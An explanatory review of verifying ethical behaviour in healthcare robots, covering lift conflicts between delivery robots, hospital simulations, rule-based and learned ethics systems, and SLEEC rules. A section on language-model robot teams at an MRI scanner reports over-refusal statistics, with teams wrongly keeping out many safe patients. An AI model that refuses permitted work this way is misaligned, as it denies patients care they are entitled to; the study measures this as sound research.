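# Formal verification of ethical behaviour in healthcare robots that compete for resources

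## Hospital robots that need the same resource

Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to show that a system meets a precisely worded requirement. Engineers apply it to railway signalling, aircraft software and computer chips, where mistakes are expensive or deadly. Some researchers in machine ethics, the study of ethical reasoning by computer systems, now apply it to ethical requirements as well. Hospitals offer many cases to study because their staff already work under rules about which patient must receive what, and how soon.

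Verifying that one robot follows such rules is already hard, and hospitals use many robots. Two robots can each have permission and a good reason to use a lift that only has room for one, and making either robot wait delays a patient. Verification then has to cover both robots, the lift and the rule that decides which robot goes first.

### What the robots do and what they share

Hospital robots mostly carry things. *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots* (Quirke, 2026) reports that 30 automated guided vehicles move laundry, food, medical equipment and waste at HOCH Health Ostschweiz, a hospital in St. Gallen, Switzerland. Their software works with a system from the lift manufacturer Schindler that coordinates the vehicles with the lifts. The hospital added the vehicles to its plans only during construction, and it will have 50 of them by the end of the renovation in 2027.

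Two Moscow hospitals have run a smaller pilot since March 2026, with three robots each. Over three months the six robots made 2,851 laboratory deliveries, 1,170 pharmacy deliveries and 569 others, according to mskagency.ru's *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026), a city news agency's report of a statement by the deputy mayor. The city also says the robots saved staff nearly 3,000 hours. That estimate looks high, because it comes to almost 40 minutes per delivery, while the robots drove an average of about 450 metres per delivery, which a person could walk in six or seven minutes.

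Sales figures give a rough sense of scale. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots across all sectors in 2025. The federation counts medical robots separately. Its *Service robots see global growth boom* reports sales of about 16,700 medical robots in 2024, including those for surgery, rehabilitation, diagnostics and laboratory analysis.

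Companion robots for older people do a different job from hospital robots, but they can create a similar resource problem on a smaller scale. In October, the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) was recruiting older people to try ElliQ, a companion robot that gives reminders and checks on their wellbeing at home. Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer’s* (2026) covers companion robots for people with dementia. These robots rarely need a lift, but two robots in a care home may need the same charger, or two residents may want one robot's company at the same hour.

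The list of shared resources is longer in a hospital. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, name lifts, charging stations, cleaning facilities and staff. Robots may also compete for medicines, since two robots cannot both collect the only dose in a ward cabinet. Staff time is the easiest resource to overlook. A robot that is essentially a locked cabinet on wheels needs people to load it, unload it at its destination and rescue it when it gets stuck. Some hospitals already use signs to settle who waits for the lift. A 2024 photograph from Danbury Hospital in Connecticut shows a delivery robot in front of service lifts marked "Robot Has Priority".

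### A simulation built on 33,079 transport requests

Siwek and Świetlicka simulated a hospital in which human transporters and delivery robots serve the same stream of requests, and counted how many deliveries came late.

The transport requests are real records from the University Medical Center Freiburg in Germany. The data covers 33,079 requests over 92 days, each with its time, origin and destination, and includes a map of the hospital's pathways. Of the 1,913 routes in the data, 88 per cent involve at least one lift ride. Nearly everything else is synthetic. The Freiburg records do not show what each transport contained, how urgent it was, when it was due, how many transporters were on shift or when the delivery arrived. The researchers filled in the contents from event counts in MIMIC, a public set of anonymised hospital records, which made 84 per cent of the requests laboratory specimens.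 They assumed that every specimen is urgent and due within 25 minutes, and also made assumptions about staffing, loading times and the number of lifts.

In the model, the dispatch rule gives a request to a robot only if one is free, no human transporter is idle, and the estimated trip time fits into the time left before the deadline. When the lifts are busy, the rule multiplies that estimate by 1 + 0.15 × P, where P is the sum of lifts in use and requests waiting for a lift, divided by the total number of lifts. With two lifts, both occupied, and two requests waiting, P is 2, and a 15-minute trip counts as 19.5 minutes. Non-urgent requests must meet further conditions, one of which keeps a robot in reserve. A transporter must load the robot, and another must receive the delivery. After carrying specimens or instruments, the robot spends seven minutes at one of two cleaning stations, which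 takes two more minutes of a transporter's time. One trip in fifty fails and needs a rescue.

Adding two robots made the service slightly worse. The share of requests that were late or unfinished rose from 6.60 per cent with human transporters alone to 6.98 per cent with two robots, an increase of 0.37 percentage points before rounding (95 per cent interval, 0.26 to 0.49). Lateness among urgent requests rose by 0.82 points, from 3.79 to 4.62 per cent. Freiburg's records average about 360 requests a day, so the overall increase amounts to a little more than one extra late or unfinished request daily. Supporting the two robots took 56.4 minutes of staff time per 100 beds per day. Using four robots raised this to about 100 minutes and increased lateness further.

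The robots were delayed mostly because they needed help from the same transporters who were making the other deliveries, and each request for help joined the same queue. A robot could therefore accept a job it appeared able to finish by the deadline, then wait at the pickup point for someone to load it.

The human roster in the comparison already met the researchers' service targets, with transporters busy for a little under half of their shifts, so robots had little lateness to reduce. The model also had no staff set aside for loading. The dispatch rule used a robot only when no transporter was idle, so all the transporters were usually busy when a robot first requested help. Siwek and Świetlicka point out that dedicated loading staff, or a fleet kept to tasks with long deadlines, might change the result. Nobody has checked the model against actual delivery times at Freiburg. The comparison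 is decent evidence that a robot's demands on staff can cancel its benefit, but it gives little indication of how often that happens in real hospitals.

The number of lifts mattered far more than the robots did. This result comes from a separate, updated model that also includes transporters' travel from their last delivery to the next pickup, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those above. Siwek and Świetlicka first ran this model with human transporters only. With a large roster, increasing the number of lifts from two to four cut the share of late or unfinished requests from 55.11 to 3.18 per cent, and the average wait for a lift from almost 37 minutes to half a minute.

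The transporters in the two-lift version were busy for only about a third of their shifts. There were enough of them, but they were in the wrong place or waiting for a lift, and hiring more would have added to the number waiting. When the researchers added two robots to this model, lateness with the large roster changed by about a tenth of a point or less under the same dispatch rule. This is little evidence for or against the robots, since they carried only about 17 of some 11,000 requests in the two-lift version. The lift figures are also limited because the model treats every lift on the campus as one pool, and the true capacity at Freiburg is unknown.

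A simulation of this kind counts late deliveries. It orders waiting tasks by priority, then by deadline, then by arrival time. We cannot tell from the number of late deliveries whether that order is ethically right. Looking at a single moment involving two patients helps with that question.

### The lift case

At minute 0, robot A is carrying pain relief due within 10 minutes, and robot B is carrying blood due within 8 minutes. Both need the same lift, which holds one robot at a time. Each trip occupies the lift for 6 minutes, and the robot makes its delivery at the end of the trip. There is no other lift, and nobody is free to carry either delivery by the stairs.

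| Order | Blood arrives (due by minute 8) | Pain relief arrives (due by minute 10) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood first | Minute 6 | Minute 12 | Pain relief 2 minutes late |
| Pain relief first | Minute 12 | Minute 6 | Blood 4 minutes late |

The first delivery arrives at minute 6 at the earliest and the second at minute 12. Both can be on time only if one deadline is minute 6 or later and the other is minute 12 or later. Here the later deadline is minute 10, so one delivery must be late.

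The hospital's rules for the two robots are norms. A norm is a statement that an action is obligatory, permitted or forbidden in given circumstances. Robot A has an obligation to deliver the pain relief by minute 10, and robot B has an obligation to deliver the blood by minute 8. Each robot also has permission to enter the lift at minute 0. A permission leaves the robot free to act or not, and it does not guarantee that the action will still be possible after another robot uses its own permission.

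The two robots are in a resource conflict, meaning that two actions, each possible alone, cannot both happen because they need the same limited resource. Each robot and each rule works when taken separately. If A were alone in the building, it would arrive at minute 6 with four minutes to spare, and B, if alone, would have two minutes to spare.

The case is also a dilemma, meaning that every available option breaks at least one applicable norm. Sending the blood first breaks robot A's obligation, and sending the pain relief first breaks robot B's. Holding both robots back delays both deliveries. The dilemma falls only on the arbiter, the program or person that decides which robot gets the contested resource. Each robot could satisfy all of its own norms by entering the lift now.

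Two robots can need the same resource without facing a dilemma. Suppose the pain relief were due within 12 minutes instead of 10. The robots would still need the same lift at the same moment, but sending the blood first would deliver it at minute 6 and the pain relief at minute 12, both in time. This is a scheduling problem with a correct answer, which a competent dispatch program will find without ethical reasoning. Many apparent ethical conflicts between hospital robots may be of this kind, and buying a second lift would eliminate some of the rest.

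### Checking the robots against a specification

Verifying the robots requires a formal specification, which states what they should do in a language with exact mathematical meaning. For example, a specification could require that b ≤ 8 and p ≤ 10, where b and p are the minutes at which the blood and the pain relief arrive, or that the two robots are never in the lift together. "Deliver urgent items promptly" is too vague to qualify.

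*Specifying Agent Ethics* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) defines verification as "establishing that the system under construction conforms to the specified requirements". Testing is one way to do this. Another is formal verification, which uses mathematical techniques to determine whether the specification holds for a formal description of the system. Formal verification has two main approaches, and the lift case is small enough to show both.

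Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a model for a violation of a property. In the lift case, a state records the minute, the position of each robot and which robot, if either, has the lift. From the starting state, A can enter, B can enter, or both can wait. The program follows every branch until both deliveries have arrived or a deadline has passed. With the original numbers, every branch ends in a missed deadline, and the program can print any of these branches as a counterexample.

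With the 12-minute deadline, one branch now succeeds, but the check still fails because the model also allows the pain relief to go first, in which case the blood arrives at minute 12. Model checking covers everything the system might do, so one good outcome among several is not enough. If the engineer adds a dispatch rule, such as "when the lift is free, send the robot with the earlier deadline", only the successful branch remains, and the model combined with that rule passes the check.

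Theorem proving derives a property from axioms in steps that a computer checks. The axioms here are that no trip starts before minute 0, that each trip lasts 6 minutes and that two trips never overlap. The second trip therefore starts at minute 6 or later and ends at minute 12 or later. Both deadlines fall before minute 12, so at least one delivery is late. This proof covers every starting time, including fractions of a minute, without a search. It also works for any lift and any pair of deadlines that are both shorter than two trip times, whereas the model checker would need a new run for each set of numbers. However, a person usually has to find the proof, or at least guide the software towards it.

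*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026), a workshop report on verifying such machines, describes a pattern common to many specifications, in which the system guarantees some properties on the assumption that others hold. Every result about the lift case takes this form. For example, the guarantee that the blood can arrive by minute 8 assumes that the trip takes 6 minutes, so it no longer applies if someone holds the door for a trolley.

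Both methods show that "b ≤ 8 and p ≤ 10" cannot be met, so verification needs some other property to check. Dennis and Fisher face a general form of this problem, since many ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer to check a machine against. One of their solutions is to check that the machine always takes the least bad option according to a stated ranking. In one of their examples, a robot had to choose between tasks near a person in danger, with Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics as a stand-in code of ethics. The model checker covered every way in which two or three tasks could compare under the laws. It confirmed that whenever the robot chose a task that broke the third law, which protects the robot itself, every alternative broke the first or the second. This established that the program followed the ranking but, as Dennis and Fisher stress, not that the ranking matched what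 the people concerned value.

The same approach works for the lift. Suppose a hospital ranks late blood as worse than late pain relief. The specification then becomes "the pain relief is late only if sending it first would have made the blood late", and an arbiter that sends the blood first satisfies it. There are several competing rules for choosing which delivery waits, and leaving the choice to a nurse uses staff time that the robots are meant to save.

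### Four principles and one lift

Medical ethics has a standard vocabulary for what is at stake. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set it out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, as four principles. Autonomy is respect for a patient's own decisions. Beneficence is the duty to do patients good, and non-maleficence the duty not to harm them. Justice asks for a fair distribution of benefits, burdens and scarce resources. (Farrell and colleagues list a similar four for trustworthy autonomous systems, with explicability where beneficence would be, so the two sets are easy to mix up.)

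In the lift case, beneficence towards one patient conflicts with non-maleficence towards the other. Bringing the pain relief on time helps the first patient but delays blood that the second may need to avoid serious injury. Justice is also relevant because the lift is scarce and both patients have a claim on it. Autonomy is not relevant to the case as it stands, but it would be if the patient in pain had agreed to wait.

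This division seems too neat. Blood also benefits a patient, and untreated pain is also a harm, so the conflict could equally be between beneficence towards one patient and beneficence towards the other. This matters for anyone writing rules, because an arbiter programmed to put non-maleficence above beneficence would still need a rule for deciding which delay counts as the harm. Beauchamp and Childress do not rank the four principles in a fixed order, so whoever programs the arbiter has to find a ranking for these two patients elsewhere.

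## Where a care robot's ethical judgement comes from

People can write down a ranking of patients' interests as rules, or a program can learn one from experts' answers to past cases. Other designs give the robot an adjustable character or weigh the arguments for each action, and the newest leave the decision to language models. The choice affects verification because a proof must be about something definite, and some of these designs are much more definite than others.

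Researchers often try out their designs on the medication dilemma, which is simpler than the lift problem because it involves only one robot, one patient and no scarce resources. The robot reminds the patient to take a medicine, and the patient refuses or doesn't take it. The robot can accept this, remind the patient again, or tell a doctor or carer. Telling someone may protect the patient's health but goes against the patient's decision.

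### Rules written by people

The most direct method is to write down what the robot must do in each situation. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), co-author Alejandro Rosas compares such a healthcare robot to a cash machine. The robot's rules have the form "if the facts are p, do x", and the programmers do all the ethical reasoning in advance. For the lift, a rule might be "if blood and pain relief need the lift at the same time, send the blood first". SLEEC rules extend this method with time limits and exceptions.

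As with the robot that followed Asimov's laws, proving that a program applies its rules correctly doesn't show that they are the right rules. To check the rules themselves, Dennis and Fisher test scenarios in which people agree on the answer. In one, an uncrewed aircraft had to make an emergency landing. Harm to people was ranked as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The model checker tried every combination of available landing sites and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if it had no empty field to use.

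A smart home that Dennis and Fisher helped to program shows why such scenarios matter. The home could switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. It followed the principle of double effect from Catholic theology, which concerns actions with both good and bad effects. One of its conditions is that a bad effect must not be the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

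In a fire at night, switching on the lights and evacuating would therefore have scored +9. But the program ruled the evacuation out because people needed the lights to find their way out, which made a bad effect, the use of electricity, the means to a good one. It had applied the principle correctly, and every number looked reasonable. Dennis and Fisher argue that the people who approve such a system could easily miss the problem, whereas checking the property "if there is a fire, the home evacuates" exposes it. The designers could not at first agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that it is no longer part of the means of escape.

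Adapting written rules to each new place also takes work. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need nearly 200 rules to fit local expectations. A delivery robot faces fewer kinds of situation than a car, but its designers still have to anticipate them or give it a consequence engine, a built-in simulation that predicts the result of each action.

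### Learning a principle from 4 cases out of 18

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to derive the rule from examples instead. Their first system, MedEthEx, advises a health worker on whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

MedEthEx treats three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles as duties, and a stronger duty can override a weaker one. It leaves out justice, the principle most relevant to sharing a lift. Each possible action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

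In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) work through the scores for one of the Andersons' medication examples. A patient refuses a medicine that would only make them a little more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify an overseer, such as a doctor.

| Option | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |
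| Difference (first row minus second) | 0 | +2 | −4 |

Neither option harms the patient, so both score 0 for non-maleficence. Notifying secures a small benefit but seriously violates the patient's autonomy. The Andersons take "don't notify" as the right answer. Their program takes the difference between the two options on each duty and compares these differences with minimum values that it has learned. It doesn't add up each row, though doing so would also favour "don't notify", by +1 to −1.

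The program learns those values through inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples. The Andersons' type of dilemma has only 18 possible cases. They gave the program four of these with the correct answers, and made four wrong examples by reversing the two actions in each. The program started from the rule that any action is better than any other, which accepts all eight examples. It then added and tightened conditions until the rule accepted only the four correct ones.

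The resulting principle was that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would violate non-maleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. A decision may not be fully autonomous if, for example, the patient doesn't understand the consequences or is in too much pain to think clearly. In the comfort example, there is no harm and only a small loss of benefit, so the principle doesn't justify a challenge.

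The learned principle gave the correct answer in all 14 remaining cases. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the Andersons took the correct answers for all 18 cases from a discussion of similar cases in one book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that other bioethicists would agree. The result shows that four cases were enough to recover the pattern in the other 14. A program could also store all 18 answers, so the main advantage of a principle is that people can read it and argue about it.

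The Andersons later built GenEth, a more general tool that arrives at principles through a dialogue with ethicists. Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH* explains that the program makes a principle no more specific than its training cases require, so the principle can give provisional answers to new cases. The robot can then justify an action by citing the part of the principle that selected it. Anderson and Anderson checked the principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the principles' judgements with those of ethicists. This is a better check than the 14 cases if the ethicists in the test did not also help to write the principle, but it still measures agreement with ethicists, who may be wrong.

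### The reminder robot

The Andersons also put a learned principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot, as they describe in *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, October 2010). A doctor enters the time for the medicine, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop. The doctor also enters the medicine's greatest benefit and how soon the patient would lose that benefit. The robot updates its duty scores as time passes. It reminds the patient when reminding scores better than staying quiet, and it emails the doctor only if the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. It might therefore remind a patient again about a missed painkiller but email the doctor about missed insulin.

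Under the article's principle, the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare, even if the refusal is fully autonomous. MedEthEx's principle includes a condition about whether the refusal is fully autonomous, so the robot may challenge some refusals that MedEthEx would accept. An engineer would need to know which version is the specification.

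A learned principle is about as easy to verify as a written one. Dennis and Fisher note that existing methods apply to any system that learns explicit rules. A model checker could check every combination of scores and confirm that the robot always follows the principle, but it could not establish whether a doctor was right to enter "no harm" for a particular medicine.

The article also describes a small resource conflict in which two residents of a care home want the television remote at the same time, and the robot gives it to the one who missed out the day before. The Andersons present this as a theoretical example. The robot they built could not do it because none of its three duties covers fairness that takes account of earlier days. They also imagine a fuller version of the robot that balances its duties to residents against its need to recharge.

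### Objections to ethicists' intuitions

Hooker and Kim object to the Andersons' reliance on ethicists' intuitions. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's moral judgements, and they argue that professional ethicists are no more reliable than anyone else. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect because, as they acknowledge, the review they cite looked at whether ethicists act on their own beliefs and did not test their intuitions.

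They also argue that the method does not help where ethicists disagree. The Andersons answer that machines should not decide by themselves in such cases. Hooker and Kim reply that making no choice is also a choice, and the lift case supports them. The blood has to enter the lift by minute 2 to arrive by minute 8. If the arbiter asks a nurse and gets no answer within two minutes, the blood will be late whatever the nurse decides.

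Another objection concerns the scores for autonomy. Hooker and Kim imagine a company that helps to send an innocent manager to prison to please ten thousand shareholders. If each shareholder gains one point, the violation of the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to rule this out, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. The score for violating the manager's autonomy shouldn't depend on how many people would gain from it. MedEthEx avoids this problem because it deals with one patient and never adds up scores across people. The objection becomes serious when a designer extends the method to several patients, as the lift case would require.

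Hooker and Kim prefer to derive rules from the requirement that a person's reasons for acting be consistent. In their account, an action violates someone's autonomy if it interferes with something they plan to do. Notifying a doctor doesn't interfere with any of the patient's plans, even if the patient would rather the doctor didn't know. Since it also brings a small benefit, their principles favour notifying, the opposite of the Andersons' answer to the same case.

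Another version covers cases where notification would take away some of the patient's privileges, and it requires informed consent beforehand. The rule becomes "if the patient has consented to notification and has not taken the medicine on time, notify". A model checker could easily handle this rule. But the account gives no weight to a patient's wish to keep a refusal private, and people still have to work out what each patient plans to do.

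Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2018 that the usual reasons for building machines that make moral decisions are weak, and that designers worried about harm can simply make machines safe. The Andersons answer in Poulsen and colleagues that ethics is about choosing the best action, which sometimes causes harm. For example, a robot looking after a child might rightly push him over to keep him from running in front of a car. The Andersons also point to the shortage of carers, and they hold the designers and builders responsible for whatever the machine does. Their co-author Alan Winfield values the research but is sceptical about using such machines in the real world, and he noted that only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed at the time.

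### A robot that may break its rules

Ramanayake and Nallur start from two written rules and let the robot break them under certain conditions. The first rule forbids disobeying the resident. The second requires a report to a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can also remind the resident again or just record the missed dose.

The robot's "character", as the researchers call it, consists of three settings: how much it favours the resident's autonomy, how much it favours the resident's wellbeing, and how much risk it may take. The idea comes from virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character of the person who acts. The robot also has a store of cases in which a care practitioner with more than ten years' experience judged whether a response was acceptable.

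In a new situation, the program looks up the three most similar cases. It breaks a rule only if those cases support doing so and the expected effects stay within the limits that the character sets. For the effect on autonomy, it scores obeying the resident as 1, recording the missed dose as 0.5 and reporting it as −0.7. A further reminder scores −0.1 multiplied by the number of follow-ups so far, so the penalty grows as reminders turn into pestering.

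The researchers tested robots with four different characters in six simulated cases. The cases varied in whether the medicine was of low, medium or high importance and whether the resident had missed no earlier doses or two. In every case the resident kept acknowledging reminders without taking the medicine.

In three of the six cases, all four robots reported the resident as soon as they could: the two with a high-importance medicine, such as insulin, and the one with a medium-importance medicine and two missed doses. The expert's judgements agreed with the rule in those cases, so the robots' characters made a difference only in the other three. For example, with a low-importance medicine and no earlier missed doses, two robots recorded the missed dose after two further reminders. The robot that favoured wellbeing reported the resident after a second failure, and the cautious robot that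 favoured autonomy only kept reminding the resident.

Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour in each case from 1 to 5. The 48 ratings averaged about 4.1. The only rating below 3 was a 2, for a robot that kept asking a resident to take a medicine of low importance.

The ratings are less reassuring than the average suggests, because the ethicists took each robot's character into account. In the case with a medium-importance medicine and two missed doses, all four robots did the same thing, yet one ethicist gave them 3, 3, 4 and 5. This ethicist expected the two robots that favoured autonomy to act accordingly, even against the expert's advice. The ratings therefore partly measure whether a robot acted according to its character, rather than whether it treated the resident well.

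An engineer could prove that this robot never breaks a rule unless the stored cases and the character both allow it. Predicting what it will do in a given situation is harder, because each new case added to the store can change what it does. Ramanayake and Nallur recommend updating the store regularly, so an engineer would have to repeat any such check after each update. They also stress that their version is a simplified demonstration and not ready for real use.

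### Weighing the arguments for each action

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sets out the ethical conflict and leaves the final decision to a person. The program builds arguments from ethical principles and facts, and each argument ends in an action. One argument attacks another if it contradicts a principle that the other relies on.

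In their example, a seriously ill patient refuses medication. The health risk and the principle of beneficence support giving the medicine, while the refusal and the principle of autonomy support not giving it. The two arguments attack each other, so the program finds two consistent positions and, without weights, has no basis for choosing between them.

The researchers then give the refusal a weight of 0.9, because the patient is very reluctant, and the health risk a weight of 0.7. They weight only the facts and do not rank the principles. An argument is as strong as the weakest fact in it, so the case for not giving the medicine has a strength of 0.9 and the case for giving it 0.7. The program slightly favours not giving it, but a person can overrule this. The program can also show a position that keeps both principles, though the person would have to ignore attacks with a strength of 0.7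 to accept it.

The researchers assumed these numbers for illustration, and the recommendation depends heavily on them. The example patient scores 0.9 for severity of illness and 0.8 for reduced mental capacity. Earlier in the paper, a patient with those scores has a risk of 0.95. If the program used that figure instead of 0.7, it would favour giving the medicine. The refusal also keeps its weight of 0.9 despite the patient's reduced mental capacity, whereas MedEthEx would first check whether such a refusal was fully autonomous.

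One can easily prove that this program favours withholding the medicine exactly when the refusal has a higher weight than the risk. For the lift, a similar program would favour whichever delivery had the higher weight, and the hospital would still have to decide what weights to give pain and a lack of blood.

### Language models at the scanner door

Language models can produce a decision from a description of the situation, without an explicit principle. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of simulated robots controlled by models that process text and images. In the hospital task, three robots had to decide whether a patient on a trolley could enter an MRI scanner room, where the magnet makes some metal objects dangerous.

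The robots had to check that every implant was allowed for the scan, the oxygen cylinder was aluminium, the infusion pump stood outside a marked line on the floor, and the patient was not wearing a skin patch with a metal layer. The evidence was spread over six rooms, and each robot could make only a few moves. Only one robot could enter the scanner room, and a different robot was the only one with access to the records room, so they had to share what they found.

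Six of the 12 cases were safe. The cases came in pairs that differed in a single document or label, such as a steel cylinder instead of an aluminium one. Other documents were misleading, including records for a different patient with the same name.

The researchers compared open discussion with a procedure they call HUDDLE. Under HUDDLE, the robots first ask each other questions and share what they know, without voting. They then mark each condition as satisfied, failed or unknown, and agree on how to find the missing information. A robot must announce a planned move so that the others can object. In an optional last step, the team stops if a minority still insists on stopping.

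The table gives the share of runs in which a team made the right decision and found all the evidence for it. The two strongest models did a harder version, which left some rules unstated and did not assign roles to the robots.

| Model | Version | Open discussion | HUDDLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Hard | 71% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hard | 75% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Easy | 42% | 67% |
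| Qwen3.8 27B | Easy | 42% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Easy | 46% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 luna | Easy | 17% | 42% |

A seventh model, Grok 4.3, had little to gain from better communication. It scored 38 per cent in open discussion, and a single controller with all the robots' information reached only 42 per cent. With 12 cases, each case accounts for about 8 percentage points, so the smaller gains in the table could come from one or two cases.

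In open discussion, teams went wrong mostly because robots did not share facts. Among the five models that did the easy version, at least one robot failed to share a necessary fact in 89 per cent of the wrong runs that the researchers analysed. HUDDLE cut this to 34 per cent. But teams ignored a shared fact in 55 per cent of wrong runs, up from 28 per cent, probably because the robots now had more misleading documents to sort through.

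The kind of error matters more to a hospital than the total, because keeping out a safe patient causes a delay, while letting in an unsafe one can injure the patient. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally. On the easy version, HUDDLE reduced the share of safe patients whom the teams wrongly kept out from 58 to 38 per cent, but the share of unsafe patients they let in rose slightly, from 23 to 28 per cent. On the hard version, unnecessary refusals fell from 56 to 46 per cent and unsafe admissions hardly changed.

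The study provides good evidence that structured discussion helps robots combine their information. It provides very little evidence about ethical judgement, because every case had a correct answer under safety rules and no robot had to weigh one patient's interests against another's.

Engineers can verify less in this design than in the others. For systems that learn purely from data, Dennis and Fisher expect at best probabilistic results that depend on strong assumptions, with testing as the alternative. Engineers could still verify the procedure around the models, for example by proving that the team always stops when a minority insists on stopping in the last step. That proof would not guarantee that the robot that saw the steel cylinder votes to stop.

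### What each design offers a verifier

| Source of judgement | What an engineer can guarantee | Data it needs | Robots in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The program follows the rules in every modelled situation | Rules, and scenarios with agreed answers | One |
| Learned principle | The program follows the principle for every combination of scores | Cases with duty scores and experts' answers | One |
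| Adjustable character | The robot breaks a rule only under the stated conditions | Rules, character settings and an expert's judgements | One |
| Weighted arguments | The recommendation follows from the weights | Rules, and a weight for each relevant fact | One |
| Language models | The team follows its voting procedure | A trained model, and test cases with known answers | Three |

Only the language models were used in a team of robots, and those robots shared one goal and made one decision. In the lift case, each robot has its own delivery, and one of them must fail. A principle learned from cases of patients refusing medicine gives no way to compare one patient's pain with another's need for blood, so a designer would have to collect new cases, each with two patients, to use it for the lift.

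## Writing clinical rules and checking them for contradictions

A hospital that chooses written rules has to turn words such as "autonomy" into instructions that a program can check. In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced one format for this, the SLEEC rule, which covers social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule has the form "when this happens, do that within this time, unless an exception applies".

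Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a five-stage procedure for using it. The first three stages produce a checked set of rules, and the last two build the rules into a robot and check its design against them. Their example is ALMI, a prototype home robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the person cook pasta and calls for help after a fall or when a smoke alarm goes off.

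### From principles to rules

The developers first list what the robot can detect and do, dividing the list into events and measures. Events happen at an instant, such as a smoke alarm going off or the robot calling for help. Measures are values the robot can look up at any time, such as whether the user is busy. Ethical questions already arise at this stage. A camera that can spot a fall also affects the privacy of everyone in the room, and a robot that can tell when someone is unwell needs a way to get help.

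Next, a group that includes ethicists, lawyers, developers and users picks the principles that matter for the robot. For ALMI these were beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. No sensor can detect autonomy, so the group chooses a measurable proxy. ALMI's proxy is assent, and the robot uses voice recognition to check whether the person agrees to a call for help. Assent can differ from what the person wants, which is one reason the conclusion of a correct proof may not hold on a ward.

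The group then writes the rules. Here are three of ALMI's in plain English.

| Rule | When | The robot must | Unless | In which case it must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | It is the user's mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is busy | Remind the user later |
| Smoke | The smoke alarm goes off | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | – | – |
| Fall | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not assent | Make no call for 4 minutes |

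In the rule language, which is almost as readable, the smoke rule is "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". The "unless" part of a rule, called its defeater, cancels the required response or replaces it with another.

Writers can also add an "otherwise" part to a rule for when the robot misses a deadline. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on DAISY, a robotic system that guides patients through triage in an emergency department. The robot must examine a patient within 30 minutes; otherwise, it must visit the patient within another 5 minutes.

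If the robot lacks a capability that the rules need, the developers go back and add it. If no combination of rules and capabilities works, Calinescu and colleagues recommend abandoning the robot, and they count this as a good outcome.

### Exceptions to exceptions

A rule can have several defeaters, and people disagree about how to read them. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) give a care-home example in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. When a resident asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. If the resident is undressed, it keeps them closed and explains why, unless the resident is also highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

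Troquard and colleagues translate this into three statements of ordinary logic. If the resident is dressed, the robot must open the curtains, regardless of the resident's distress. If the resident is undressed but not highly distressed, it must keep them closed and explain. If the resident is undressed and highly distressed, it must open them.

In the language that Calinescu and colleagues use, the last defeater (exception) whose condition is true takes priority, whether or not the earlier conditions are true. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which is about applying such rules while a robot is working, also gives the last defeater priority.

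Both readings give the same result for the original curtain rule, but they can differ if the rule changes slightly. Suppose the second exception were "unless there is smoke in the room, in which case call for help", and a dressed resident asks the robot to open the curtains while the room is filling with smoke. The robot opens the curtains under the first reading and calls for help under the second. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) criticises the logic behind the first reading for a related reason, arguing that it becomes inconsistent when "unless" appears more than once, and proposes a different structure.

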